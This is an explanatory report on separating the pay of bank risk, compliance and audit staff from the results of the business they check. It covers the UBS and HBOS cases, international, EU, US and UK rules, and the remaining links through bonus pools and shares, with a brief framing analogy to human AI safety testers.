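# Separating the pay of risk and control staff from business results: banking rules and AI safety testers

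## What does it mean to insulate a checker's pay, and why do it?

Control staff are the bank employees in risk management, compliance and internal audit who check their colleagues' work. They approve or refuse trades, set limits on lending, value the bank's positions and look for breaches of the law. The activities they check ultimately fund their salaries and bonuses. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, regulators told banks to loosen that connection by insulating control staff's pay, so that it does not rise or fall with the results of the business they check. AI companies face a similar problem with their safety testers, the employees who run or interpret tests for dangerous capabilities or behaviour in AI models.

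Suppose a bank's mortgage-trading desk wants to buy a large block of bonds and needs the signature of its assigned risk officer, whose bonus depends partly on the desk's profit. If the purchase goes ahead, the desk books a profit this year and the officer earns more. Refusing would shrink even a scrupulous officer's bonus, along with the bonuses of the traders sitting nearby. The losses that a refusal would prevent may be three years away, or may never come.

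Banks usually sort their staff into "three lines of defence". The first line is the business units that earn revenue, such as a trading desk or a lending division, which should control their own risks. The second is the risk and compliance functions, which set policy and challenge the business. The third is internal audit, which tests whether the other two do their jobs. In practice, the lines are less distinct. HBOS, a British bank that failed in October 2008, kept a first-line risk team inside each division, and each team reported to the head of the business it checked, according to *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), the official inquiry by Britain's two main financial regulators, the FCA and PRA.

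### The parts of a pay packet

Fixed pay is salary. Variable pay depends on performance and is mostly an annual bonus. Banks often pay part of it in equity, meaning shares, options or other rights whose value depends on the company's value. An employee fully owns promised equity only when it vests, usually after a period of service. Deferral means paying part of an award years after the employee earned it, which gives the bank time to see how the year's business turned out. If it turned out badly, the bank can cancel an award it has not yet paid (malus) or recover one it has already paid (clawback).

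These terms were used loosely at first. The Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), the document behind most later rules, uses "clawback" for the reversal of awards still held in escrow, which is now called malus. By then the Swiss bank UBS had announced a "bonus/malus" system for its top executives, to start in 2009, as Employee Benefits reported. Ordinary vesting does not have the same effect because, as the Financial Stability Forum pointed out, an employee normally forfeits unvested shares only by leaving. An employee who makes a bad trade and stays therefore loses money only if the trade lowers the share price.

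### Four things a bank can separate

A bank can insulate pay in one respect and leave it exposed in another, so it helps to take the risk officer's bonus apart.

Four features of an officer's pay can tie it to business results. The first is the performance measure, which might be the desk's profit, or the accuracy of the risk reports and the speed with which problems come to light. The second is the source of the bonus money. If the bonus comes out of the desk's own pool, an officer with excellent scores will still do poorly in a bad year. The third is who sets the pay. Good scores offer little protection if the head of the desk decides the officer's bonus or has a say in it. The fourth is the form of payment. An officer who receives bank shares still has a stake in the bank's results long after the bonus is settled, even if it was settled on proper criteria.

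One of UBS's compensation reports describes an arrangement for about 200 "key risk takers and controllers", whose deferred equity vests in full only if their own division is profitable (or, for staff in the corporate centre, if the whole group is). A controller inside a division may therefore have an independent boss and scorecard but still hold shares that depend on the division's profit. That controller could lose shares by letting through a ruinous trade, but also by blocking a lucrative one in a year when the division is close to a loss.

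### What an adverse finding costs the checker

The size of the temptation is easy to write down:

personal cost = H × p × d

H is the value of the checker's holding, p is the chance that the finding changes the bank's decision, and d is the fraction of its value that the holding loses if the decision changes. Suppose a risk officer holds $200,000 of unvested bank shares and concludes that the bank should sell most of its mortgage bonds. The officer sees a 50% chance that management will agree, and expects the share price to fall 6% if the bank sells, because investors had counted on the bonds' income. The officer's expected loss from the finding is then $200,000 × 0.5 × 0.06, or $6,000.

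The cost grows with p, so it is highest for people whose judgement affects the decision. An officer with a veto faces nearly the whole loss, but someone who writes a memo that nobody reads faces almost none of it. The cost also depends on d. One refused trade hardly moves the share price of a large bank, and the Financial Stability Forum observed that most employees below the top regard the firm's performance as almost independent of their own actions. The same refusal can greatly reduce a bonus that depends on a single desk's results.

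The formula leaves out promotion, dismissal and the anger of colleagues. It also leaves out the money the officer could lose by keeping quiet, since the shares collapse too if the bonds collapse before the shares vest. Equity can therefore give a checker a reason to speak up, if the danger surfaces while the checker still holds the shares.

A personal stake can distort an officer's judgement in two ways. The officer may deliberately shade it, by signing off a trade they believe is dangerous or knowingly choosing the lower of two loss estimates. Or the officer may be unconsciously biased, which psychologists have studied in experiments, and sincerely come to believe that the trade is safe after questioning bad news more closely than good news. Malus and clawback may deter deliberate shading, since an investigator can later find evidence of it, such as an email. They are much less effective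 against unconscious bias, because the officer doesn't notice making a choice. Removing the stake should in principle help with both.

### UBS: pressure on the controllers

UBS lost more than most of its competitors in the American mortgage collapse. It wrote down about $42.8 billion from the start of 2007 to the middle of 2008, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008). Roughly half came from the top, or "super senior", slices of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). UBS's investment bank created CDOs by bundling mortgage securities and dividing the bundles into slices by order of repayment. It sold the riskier slices to investors and kept the super senior ones, which were rated AAA and yielded very little. It held $50 billion of them when the market turned.

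In April 2008 UBS published a report to its shareholders on the causes of its subprime losses. According to AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008), the bank said its market risk control team had failed to sufficiently "challenge" the CDO desk as the holdings grew. UBS also blamed pay, in findings reproduced in a blog post, *UBS and the pay problem* (2008). It had measured bonuses against gross revenue after personnel costs, without formally accounting for the quality or durability of the earnings. A trader could borrow cheaply on the strength of UBS's credit rating, buy something that yielded slightly more, and collect a bonus as if the income came from skill. The CDO desk earned fees of about 1.25% to 1.5% on deals built from riskier "mezzanine" material, against 0.3% to 0.5% on high-grade ones. The bank booked the profit on many transactions on the first day, so later losses did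 not directly reduce the bonus. Poor ratings from internal audit had little effect on anyone's pay.

These findings concern traders and other business staff, not risk controllers. FinanceAsia's *All eyes on UBS* reported that before the bank's February 2008 shareholder meeting, Ethos, a Swiss alliance of pension funds, asked how UBS paid its risk control staff and what measures it used to judge the chief risk control officer's function. The compensation findings in the April report don't settle either question. The UBS case is therefore good evidence that traders had strong reasons to push against their controllers, but weak evidence about the controllers' own bonuses.

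The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that the people responsible for risk control at UBS had recognised the dangers and deliberately ignored them. It did describe daily pressure from the front desk for quick decisions that suited the business, and a tendency to carry out risk checks and valuations "as speedily and sparingly as possible". UBS had rejected harsher assumptions in its risk simulations as unrealistic. Its controllers shared the traders' belief that the bank could sell some $30 billion of supposedly liquid securities within a month at an acceptable price.

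Unconscious bias would look roughly like that from outside, but so would plain ignorance. The Commission noted that virtually every other market player made the same errors, and supervisors missed the danger too. UBS's research analysts, who worked apart from the trading operation, published many gloomy reports on subprime mortgages in 2007, but even they did not expect AAA-rated securities to be affected. Insulated pay might have led UBS's checkers to work more slowly and with more suspicion, but it is hard to see how it would have given them knowledge that hardly anyone had.

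### HBOS and the dismissal of Paul Moore

The FCA and PRA reported that HBOS had aligned the pay of its divisional risk teams with the performance of the divisions they worked in, and that the teams had grown too close to those divisions' targets. The regulators wrote that the teams' objectivity "could have been compromised", but did not trace any particular bad loan to a risk officer's bonus.

The better-known HBOS story concerns someone more senior, Paul Moore, who was head of Group Regulatory Risk. This was a second-line post at the centre of the bank, and he reported to the finance director, Mike Ellis. According to the FCA and PRA, HBOS told Moore on 8 November 2004 that it was making him redundant, and he left at the end of December. (Moore (2009), in *Paul Moore's memo in full*, says he held the job between 2002 and 2005, while the regulators say he held it only in 2004.) HBOS created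 the post of group risk director above his level and gave it to Jo Dawson, a manager with a sales background, who would now oversee an area she had previously run.

The reason Moore lost his job is disputed. He told the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, that HBOS had dismissed him for doing his work well and making whistleblowing disclosures. He later alleged that he had been warning that the bank was "going too fast", as Risk.net reported in *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower*. James Crosby, who was chief executive of HBOS when Moore was dismissed, resigned as the FSA's deputy chairman in February 2009 after Moore took the story to Parliament. Crosby has denied that HBOS removed Moore for challenging it, and the bank's former chairman, Lord Stevenson, made similar claims, according to The Herald.

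HBOS had commissioned the accountancy firm KPMG to investigate. After some 80 hours of interviews with 28 people, KPMG concluded in April 2005 that it had seen no evidence that Moore lost his job for "performing his job too well". It gave much weight to his poor relationships with senior colleagues and found nothing to suggest that Dawson was unfit for her post. But KPMG was also the bank's external auditor, and Moore had once been a partner there. The FCA and PRA judged KPMG's appointment inappropriate "even by the standards of the time". They added that the review seemed comprehensive and that Moore had not objected to KPMG at the outset. They also noted that Crosby had complained to the firm about its interviewing "far too many people for far too long".

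The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. A head of risk who challenges powerful colleagues will probably get on badly with some of them, and KPMG relied partly on the opinions of the bank's directors. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a checker's bad relationships came from poor social skills or from doing the job well.

Moore's allegations were about his job, which no rule on bonuses would have saved. They bear on the person who decides. City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* records that Moore later pointed to a conflict of interest in the reporting lines, because risk staff took their warnings to executives who were responsible for growth. Career advancement is also a form of reward. Crosby told the FSA that Dawson needed to succeed as group risk director so that she could use the post as a launch pad for a more senior one, and after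 about a year she moved up. By her own later description, the function she led had no veto over any decision. In the formula, p was low, and insulating pay does not raise it.

### The regulators' argument in 2009

The Financial Stability Forum, an international body of financial authorities, issued its principles in April 2009, two months after Moore's evidence. It argued that pay matters because risk-takers can overwhelm, evade or capture risk controls, which would stop any excess if they worked perfectly. It wanted traders' bonuses to depend on risk as well as profit. This made the independence of control staff more important than before, because traders would have a new reason to pressure the people whose risk measures affected their bonuses. The Forum therefore asked banks to pay control staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and to keep front-line personnel from influencing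 that pay. It also wanted the pay to match the importance of the role, since low pay would attract weaker staff and undermine their authority.

It doubted that banks would do this alone. They compete for the same employees, and a bank that reformed by itself would come under pressure to return to the industry's habits.

The evidence for these principles was weaker than their confident wording suggests. The Forum cited surveys in which more than 80% of market participants said that pay practices had helped risks to build up, but those surveys recorded opinions about bank pay in general. The Forum called pay "one factor among many" in the crisis. In *Compensation Practices*, its successor, the Financial Stability Board, now calls pay "a key contributing factor". For control staff, the Forum reasoned from incentives and did not compare banks that insulated their checkers' pay with banks that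 did not.

Another of its principles, however, asks banks to tie the size of the bonus pool to the whole firm's performance and to shrink bonuses in bad years. A risk officer paid from that pool will still earn more when the bank does better, even with an independent boss and independent targets.

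## What do banking rules require for the pay of control staff?

The banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis separate control staff's pay from the results of the business lines they check. None of them fully separates it from the results of the whole bank, and several tie senior control staff's pay to those results by calling for banks to pay part of large bonuses in shares. The EU and British rules are binding, while the international standards and the main American text are guidance that supervisors use when they examine a bank.

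### The international standards of 2009

The Financial Stability Forum made independent pay for control staff the third of its nine principles of April 2009. It warned in the commentary that control staff lose their independence if short-term measures have an important effect on their pay. The warning is not limited to measures of the business they check, so it also counts against tying much of a risk officer's bonus to the whole bank's annual profit.

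In September 2009 the Forum's successor, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), turned some of the principles into more specific instructions. In its *Implementation Standards*, the FSB (2009) asked banks to set the pay of risk and compliance employees independently of other business areas, and to judge those employees "principally" by whether their function meets its objectives. The standard doesn't mention internal auditors. The word "principally" allows other measures, including the bank's profit.

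Other standards tie part of senior control staff's pay to the bank's results. They cover senior executives and anyone else whose actions materially affect the bank's risk, which would normally include a chief risk officer. The FSB wanted a substantial part of these people's pay to be variable and to depend on individual, business-unit and firm-wide performance. It asked banks to defer roughly 40% to 60% of that variable pay for at least three years, and more than 60% for the most senior people. More than half of the variable pay should be in shares or similar instruments. If the firm or the business line does badly during the deferral period, the bank should take back deferred cash that has not yet vested.

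The standards contain no exception for control staff. A bank that follows all of them will judge its chief risk officer mainly on the risk function's work, but will also use firm-wide measures and pay much of the bonus in shares. The FSB did not say how much weight each measure should get.

Neither document is law. The leaders of the G20 countries endorsed the principles in London in April 2009 and the standards in Pittsburgh that September, according to the FSB's *View the Standard*. The Basel Committee, which coordinates banking supervisors, published a method for assessing banks against them in January 2010. Enforcement was left to national authorities. The FSB expected them to act promptly against banks that fell short, and the Forum had suggested that they could demand more capital from a bank that would not change. The Forum also warned that firms that paid little attention to how they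 governed pay might adopt policies that looked right, but that "substance is likely to be lacking".

### Articles 92 and 94 of the EU Directive

The EU made the separation a legal requirement in its Capital Requirements Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive 2013/36/EU*, 2013), which took effect at the start of 2014. Each member state must write the directive's requirements into national law, and that law, rather than the directive itself, binds the banks.

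The central provision, point (e) in the second paragraph of *Article 92, Remuneration policies*, requires control staff to be independent from the units they oversee and to have appropriate authority. The bank must pay them for achieving the objectives of their own function, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". This is stricter than the FSB's standard because it omits the qualifier "principally". A bank would break the rule if it based even a tenth of a risk officer's bonus on the profit of the desk they check.

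Point (e) of Article 92 is harder to apply to a chief risk officer, who oversees every business line, than to an officer who covers one desk. Read literally, it would rule out any link between the chief risk officer's bonus and the bank's results, since those results come from the areas the officer controls. But Article 94, which applies in addition to Article 92 and has no exception for control staff, requires banks to base performance-related pay on a combination of the individual's performance, the business unit's performance and the bank's overall results.

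Under point (f), the remuneration committee, which consists of non-executive directors, must directly oversee the pay of senior officers in risk management and compliance. If a bank has no such committee, the board must do this in its supervisory role. This makes it harder for a chief executive who dislikes a warning to punish the head of risk by cutting their bonus. The chief executive can still have some influence, because the committee may rely on management to propose the pay and describe how the officer performed. Point (f) doesn't cover the head of internal audit, although audit staff fall under point (e).

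Both points apply to material risk takers, the employees whose work can significantly change the bank's risks. Article 92 requires this group to include directors and senior managers, staff who manage control functions or important business units, and some employees of those units who earn €500,000 or more. The head of compliance is therefore in the group, but a junior analyst who checks trades for the compliance department probably isn't, even though junior staff are often the first to see a problem.

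Article 94 governs how banks pay variable remuneration to material risk takers. Suppose a large bank pays its head of compliance a salary of €300,000 and awards a bonus of €150,000. The bonus is within the legal limit of 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders approve. The bank must defer at least 40% of the bonus, or €60,000, for at least four years (five if the officer is part of the senior management of a significant bank). It must also pay at least half of both the immediate and the deferred parts in shares or similar instruments. The officer therefore gets at most €45,000 in cash straight away, with another €45,000 in shares that the officer must keep for a while. The deferred €60,000 can vest no faster than in equal yearly portions. For a particularly large bonus, the bank must defer at least 60%.

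"Similar instruments" include certain kinds of debt that the bank can write down or turn into shares when it gets into trouble. Under Article 94, banks should use a balance of shares and such debt where possible. A checker who holds the debt loses money if the bank comes close to failing, but gains little if it has a very profitable year. With shares, the checker gains from both safety and profit, and may have to choose between them.

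Banks need not defer a bonus, or pay any of it in shares, if it is €50,000 or less and makes up no more than a third of the employee's pay. Banks with assets of up to €5 billion are also exempt unless they count as large institutions, and a member state can raise that ceiling to €15 billion for some of them. The share requirement therefore applies mainly to senior control staff at bigger banks. Their findings are also the most likely to change a decision, so the probability p in the earlier formula for a checker's personal cost is high for them.

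Deferred pay can also shrink after it is awarded, because it vests only if the bank can afford it and the performance of the bank, the unit and the individual justifies it. Banks must be able to apply malus or clawback to as much as the whole bonus, especially when an employee took part in conduct that caused significant losses or failed to meet standards of fitness and propriety. A risk officer who approved a ruinous trade could lose money this way. Article 94 has no provision to protect the bonus of an officer who blocked a profitable trade and so contributed to the poor results that reduced everyone's bonuses.

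This wording includes the 2019 amendments and was in force at the end of 2020. The EU amended the Directive again in 2024, and member states had to apply most of the changes from January 2026, so some details may now differ.

### How the European Banking Authority fills the gaps

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, writes detailed guidelines on how banks and their supervisors should apply the Directive. The guidelines are not law, but the EBA's founding regulation requires banks and national supervisors to make every effort to comply with them. It also requires a supervisor that does not intend to comply to give its reasons.

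Section 12 of the EBA's *Guidelines on sound remuneration policies under CRD* (2021) covers the pay of control staff, including internal auditors. The EBA says their pay should be "predominantly fixed" and high enough for the bank to hire qualified and experienced people. The method a bank uses to set their variable pay should not compromise their objectivity and independence. The EBA gives no percentage for "predominantly", but the word ordinarily means that fixed pay should exceed variable pay. On that reading, a bank could still award a salary of €300,000 and a bonus of €200,000.

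Under section 14.1.3, the bank should appraise control staff and set their variable pay separately from the units they control. The EBA extends this to business decisions in which the control function takes part, such as approving a new product. For example, a compliance officer who approves a new type of mortgage should not earn more because the mortgage sells well. Without this extension, a bank might argue that the officer had contributed to the product's success.

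The EBA also says banks should consider a significantly lower ratio of variable to fixed pay for control staff than for the units they control. For example, a bank that allows its traders a bonus of up to 100% of salary might set a limit of 40% for risk officers. But a bank that considered a lower ratio and rejected it would still have done what the EBA asked.

The Directive leaves unclear whether variable pay for control staff may depend on the performance of the whole bank. The EBA allows this "to some extent", without setting a figure, but says the pay should be based predominantly on control objectives. The same applies to a chief risk officer who sits on the management board. This compromise is sensible for an officer who checks a single desk, because one desk rarely determines a large bank's profit, but it is much less convincing for the chief risk officer, whose advice can change the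 results of the whole bank.

The EBA is stricter with supervisory directors, who oversee management. Under its guidelines, they should receive only fixed pay, with no incentives based on the bank's performance, to deal with conflicts of interest. If a bank exceptionally gives them variable pay in shares, it should protect their independent judgement, for example by making them hold the shares until their term ends. The EBA chose not to apply the same approach to control staff, and the guidelines don't explain why. One possible reason is that control staff are full-time employees whom banks must recruit and motivate, often in competition with other banks that pay bonuses.

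#### Control objectives can carry business results

It is hard to keep business results out of control objectives, as the EBA's own examples show: the Tier 1 ratio, the non-performing loan ratio, the recovery rate on such loans, and audit findings.

The non-performing loan ratio is the share of a bank's loans on which borrowers have fallen seriously behind. Suppose a bank has lent €100 billion and €3 billion of that has gone bad, a ratio of 3%. It then lends another €20 billion in a year. Hardly any of the new loans have had time to go bad, so the ratio falls to about 2.5%, even though the old bad loans are still there and the new ones may turn out worse. A risk officer with a bonus tied to this ratio would therefore gain, at least for a while, from rapid growth like that which Paul Moore said he had warned about at HBOS. An officer who helps decide which loans count as non-performing would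 also have a reason to count fewer.

The Tier 1 ratio compares a bank's core capital with its risk-weighted assets. It improves when the bank sheds risky assets, which gives a risk officer paid on the ratio a reason for caution, but it also improves when the bank makes a profit and keeps it. The effect of tying auditors' pay to audit findings depends heavily on how the bank uses the findings. A bonus that rises with the number of serious problems found gives an auditor a reason to look harder, and possibly to exaggerate, while one that rises when a unit has few problems gives the auditor a reason to look away. In either case the bank can truthfully say that it pays its auditors for "control objectives", so an outsider would need to see the scorecard to know which kind of bonus it uses.

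#### The money still comes from the bank

A bank can follow section 14.1.3 and still fund control staff's bonuses from its profits. The EBA allows banks to set one bonus pool for the whole institution and then divide it among the business units and control functions. It wants the size of the pool to reflect the bank's financial results, its capital and its risks. A compliance department that meets all its objectives may therefore receive less bonus money after a bad year for the bank.

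This brings the Forum's principle on bonus pools into European guidance and protects the bank's capital. The EBA asks banks to record how they determined the pool and each person's pay, so supervisors have at least some evidence to check.

A bank cannot avoid the rules by labelling variable pay as fixed. If it pays a "fixed" salary in shares, the EBA wants supervisors to consider whether the shares link the salary to the bank's performance and so make it variable. The EBA also treats promising a fixed number of shares, instead of a fixed amount of money, as circumvention. These provisions apply to material risk takers generally, but they are directly relevant to a bank that claims to have insulated its control staff by cutting their bonuses and giving them regular shares instead.

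The detailed performance criteria probably don't apply to every control employee. The EBA placed them (section 14.1.3) in a part on material risk takers, but it placed the rule that pay should be mostly fixed (section 12) in a part on specific functions. That rule should therefore cover a junior compliance analyst, while the performance criteria apply chiefly to senior colleagues.

### American guidance and an unfinished rule

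In June 2010, four American banking agencies issued the *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies*. They were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the now-defunct Office of Thrift Supervision, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

The agencies addressed control staff under their second principle, that pay should be compatible with effective controls and risk management. Banks should pay these employees enough to attract and retain qualified people, and should avoid conflicts of interest. Their incentive pay should depend primarily on meeting the objectives of their own functions, such as adherence to internal controls, and not "substantially" on the financial performance of the business units they review.

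The word "substantially" makes the American guidance looser than EU law. An American bank that based a tenth of a risk officer's bonus on the trading desk's profit could argue that it had complied. The agencies also set no preferred balance of fixed and variable pay for control staff, and no minimum percentage for deferral or payment in shares. They suggested that large banks defer a substantial part of senior executives' incentive pay and pay a significant part in equity that vests over several years. Like the Forum, they doubted that equity would do much to restrain lower-level employees.

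The guidance also suggests that risk managers have a role in other employees' pay, by reviewing the risks those employees take and approving the risk measures that banks use to adjust bonuses. The agencies warned that employees might try to influence these measures to increase their own pay, which could also make the measures less reliable for ordinary risk management. A trader who persuades a risk officer to accept a low estimate of risk can get both approval for the trade and a larger bonus for it.

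Such guidance lacks the force of a regulation, but examiners use it. The agencies said they would take supervisory or enforcement action where necessary to correct serious deficiencies. According to *Bank Regulation* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, regulators examined executive pay at 15 of 21 large banks from 2017 to 2022 and raised ten concerns at eight institutions. Those figures cover executive pay in general, so they don't show how often examiners looked at the pay of control staff.

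The OCC still treats the guidance as current. In its *Supporting Statement* for renewing the related record-keeping requirements, the agency wrote that the guidance "plays a critical role in addressing misaligned compensation incentives". It counted 1,010 banks within scope and estimated that a large bank needs about 40 hours a year to keep its records up to date. PolicyRisk's *OCC Renews Guidance Collection on Fair Bank Incentive Compensation Policies* (2026) dates the renewal notice to 17 February 2026. The renewal is good evidence that the guidance is current for banks under the OCC, but it doesn't establish how the Federal Reserve and the FDIC now use it.

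Examiners may be giving less attention to how banks pay control staff. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC told them to focus on material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. A flawed bonus scheme for compliance officers is a weakness in a bank's controls, but it may take years to cause a loss, so an examiner could find it hard to present as a material financial risk. The guidance would then have less practical effect, even if no one withdrew it.

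#### Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress sought firmer rules in Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the financial crisis. It gave six agencies until 21 April 2011 to issue joint regulations or guidelines prohibiting incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the regulators of credit unions and housing finance.

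Six US agencies have never finished their joint rule on incentive pay. All six proposed a version in April 2011 and received more than 10,000 comments, according to Davis Polk (2024), a law firm. They proposed a different version in 2016, which drew more than 100. In May 2024 the OCC (2024) announced that it and other agencies were proposing the 2016 text again. The Federal Reserve and the SEC did not take part. This blocked the proposal because the law requires all six agencies to act together. The FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, said the proposal would not advance unless every agency signed on, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Some banking agencies seek to once again place restrictions on incentive compensation* (2024).

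The GAO attributed the delay partly to disagreement among agency leaders, some of whom wanted general principles against inappropriate risk-taking while others wanted specific, stricter requirements. In February 2025 the GAO recommended that each agency help finish the rule as soon as practicable, and all six agreed. Less than two weeks later the FDIC, under a new Republican-led board, withdrew from the proposal (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC withdraws proposed rules on brokered deposits, corporate governance, executive pay*, 2025).

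By September 2025 the SEC had moved the joint rule from its short-term agenda to its long-term one, according to The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025). There is no sign that the agencies have revived it since. Section 956 still requires the agencies to write a rule, but more than fifteen years after the deadline it has produced no requirement for banks. American banks have only the 2010 guidance on control staff's pay.

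### The British reform of October 2025

Britain wrote the EU's pay requirements into its own rules before it left the EU, and has since begun to loosen them. The Prudential Regulation Authority published *Remuneration Reform* (2025), a joint policy statement with the FCA, on 15 October 2025. The new rules came into force the next day for performance years starting after that date. Banks could apply the changes to deferral and payment in shares earlier, including to past awards that had not yet vested.

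The minimum deferral period is now four years for all material risk takers subject to the deferral rules. Some senior managers previously had to wait seven years. The regulators first proposed cutting this to five years, but chose four after banks and others responded to the consultation. They based the choice partly on the PRA's analysis. In recent years, 70% of bad outcomes had come to light within four years of the original decision, but less than half within three. For the remaining 30%, the regulators rely on other measures, including freezing an employee's awards during an investigation and reducing bonuses from later years.

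Banks also have to defer less of the largest bonuses. They must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of anything above that. For a £1 million bonus, this means deferring £468,000, down from £600,000 under the old rules.

The change in the form of payment matters more for control staff. Banks must still pay at least half of the bonus in shares or similar instruments, but they no longer have to split the immediate and deferred parts equally. For example, a risk officer might receive a bonus of £200,000, of which the bank defers 40%. Under the old rules, the officer got £60,000 in cash at once, and the deferred £80,000 was half cash and half shares. Now the bank can pay £100,000 in cash at once and the whole deferred £80,000 in shares. The total paid in shares is £100,000 in both cases, but the amount that depends on the share price for years doubles from £40,000 to £80,000.

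The regulators see this as an improvement because deferred shares are more sensitive to the firm's performance. That makes sense for a trader, who should share in losses that appear later, but it ties a risk officer's pay more closely to results that the officer's own findings may reduce.

Banks may now exempt a material risk taker from certain pay rules, including deferral, if total pay is no more than £660,000 and variable pay is no more than 33% of it. The old threshold was £44,000 of variable pay. A risk manager who earns £300,000, including a £90,000 bonus, would now qualify. Control staff should have mostly fixed pay, so many of them are likely to qualify. If their bank pays the bonus in cash, they will have less of a stake in its share price, but the bank will have less deferred pay to cancel if they fail at their jobs.

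The separation of control staff's pay from the business they check appears to still be required. The amendments the regulators describe concern deferral, forms of payment, the identification of material risk takers and individual accountability, and none loosens that separation. The FCA now largely refers to the PRA's pay rules instead of keeping its own set, and it can enforce those rules as if they were its own.

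The reform also requires banks to hold senior managers accountable, through their pay, for their performance against the PRA's supervisory priorities. This suits control staff because it gives a chief risk officer a target that is set outside the bank and does not rise with its profit. The officer must also oversee how the bank identifies its material risk takers, although the regulators dropped an earlier proposal for "active involvement" after some respondents called it too operational.

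### The rules compared

| Text | Force and status in late 2026 | Link to the business they check | Link to whole-bank results | Deferral and payment in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB principles and standards (2009) | International standard, not law | Pay independent of the areas overseen; measures "principally" the function's own objectives | Allowed; the bonus pool should follow the firm's performance | For senior staff and others with a material impact on risk: about 40–60% for at least three years; more than half in shares or similar |
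| EU Directive, Article 92 and Article 94 | Binds through national law; amended again in 2024 | Prohibited | Unclear for control staff; Article 94 requires overall results to count | At least 40% for at least four years; at least half in shares or similar; exemptions for small banks and small bonuses |
| EBA guidelines (2021) | Guidance with a duty to make every effort to comply | Separate appraisal; mostly fixed pay | Allowed "to some extent" | Details on applying Article 94 |
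| US interagency guidance (2010) | Guidance; the OCC still uses it | Not "substantially" based on the unit's financial results | No specific limit | No fixed percentages |
| US section 956 | Law that requires a joint rule; no final rule | None in force | None in force | None in force |
| UK rules after the PRA reform (2025) | Binding | Separation apparently unchanged | No change in the reform | 40% up to £660,000 and 60% above it, for at least four years; half in shares or similar, with a freer split; wider exemption |

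## How does business performance still reach control staff's pay?

Within about three years of the financial crisis, the large banks that regulators reviewed had mostly stopped basing control staff's bonuses on the results of the business lines those staff check, but they still tied the bonuses to the results of the whole bank. Banks that used financial measures for control staff were already switching to bank-wide ones in March 2010, according to the FSB's *Thematic Review on Compensation* (2010).

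A business line's profit can still affect a risk officer's pay through the bonus pool, the officer's scorecard and the bank's share price. The line's managers also have some influence, because they may comment on the officer's work, offer the officer a better job or press for dismissal.

### Bonus pools and scorecards

Banks can set bonuses from the top down or from the bottom up, as the Basel Committee's *Compensation Principles and Standards Assessment Methodology* (2010) explains. A top-down bank starts with a single pool whose size depends on the bank's results, as the EBA's guidelines allow. A bottom-up bank first decides what each employee has earned and then adds up those amounts to get the pool, so a compliance officer who met every objective could get a full bonus even in a loss-making year.

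Top-down pools are common. The EBA's *Survey on the implementation of the CEBS Guidelines on Remuneration Policies*, based on questions put to 21 national supervisors in late 2011, found that many banks used some version of this method. The FSB (2021) reported that firms most often based the size of the pool on annual profit and similar measures. When firms changed their pay arrangements during the pandemic, they most often cut or cancelled bonus pools or individual bonuses. A cut to a bank-wide pool would normally affect control staff too, although they had not caused the pandemic.

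Profit only partly determines the bonus pool. The EBA's survey found that the need to match competitors' pay often overrode the risk measures that banks used to set their pools. This can keep bonuses up in a bad year, although it probably helps a trader with a rival offer more than it helps an internal auditor.

The most detailed account of how banks changed control staff's bonuses is the Federal Reserve's *Incentive Compensation Practices* (2011), based on a review of 25 large banks that began in late 2009. The review covered 16 American firms and the American operations of nine foreign ones. The Federal Reserve concluded that the banks had completed much of the necessary work. They usually judged control staff on how well they carried out their oversight duties, and some had moved control staff from business-line bonus pools into separate ones.

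At some banks, however, junior control staff who worked inside a business line still got their bonuses from that line's pool. The Federal Reserve considered this acceptable if their work had nothing to do with decisions about risk or other people's bonuses, a condition the divisional risk teams at HBOS would not have met.

These findings are encouraging but hard to check. The Federal Reserve used confidential information, did not say how many banks followed each practice, and was reporting on changes it had demanded. The FSB (2019) was more cautious about bank pay in general. It found that most banks had adopted practices that reduce the potential for inappropriate risk-taking, but most still needed to confirm that these practices worked.

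Profit affects chief risk officers' pay more directly than through a shared bonus pool. For its 2021 report, the FSB asked authorities in 24 jurisdictions about pay at their largest firms, including up to five banks in each. Almost all reported that banks used profitability measures, most often some form of return on equity, to assess the chief risk officer. Financial measures typically made up less than half of the assessment, a smaller share than for chief executives. The FSB counted jurisdictions, not banks, so a country where one of five banks used profitability measures may look the same as a country where all five did.

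In some jurisdictions, firms also judged the chief risk officer on cost savings. The FSB warned that this could lead to too little spending on risk control. Such an officer could earn more by leaving jobs in the risk department unfilled.

### From one business line to the whole bank

A rule against paying a risk officer on a business line's profit does not stop that profit from counting, because it is also part of the bank's profit. If the officer's bonus depends on the bank's total, a euro lost in property lending reduces it by as much as a euro lost anywhere else. The effect depends on the size of the line:

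fall in the bank's profit = s × f

Here s is the line's normal share of the bank's profit, and f is the fraction by which the line's own profit falls. If a desk that normally earns 1% of the bank's profit sees its profit halve, the bank's profit falls by 0.5%. The same fall at a division that earns 40% lowers the bank's profit by 20%.

The Federal Reserve thought that firm-wide results were, in most cases, too weakly linked to control decisions to create a significant conflict of interest. It gave no figures. The arithmetic supports its view for an officer who checks a single desk, but not for a chief risk officer.

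Paying control staff in shares also ties their pay to business results, and the effect can come sooner. The share price can fall as soon as a bank announces that it will stop a profitable kind of lending, before the accounts show any loss of income. The debt that EU law allows in place of some of the shares would suit control staff better, but the EBA found in its survey that banks were not using it. They used shares or, more often, "phantom shares", which track the share price.

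### A chief risk officer's bad year

Suppose a chief risk officer at a large EU bank has a salary of €600,000 and a target bonus of €400,000. The bank bases 70% of the officer's assessment on risk-management objectives and 30% on its return on equity. It normally makes €2 billion in profit, including €800 million from property lending.

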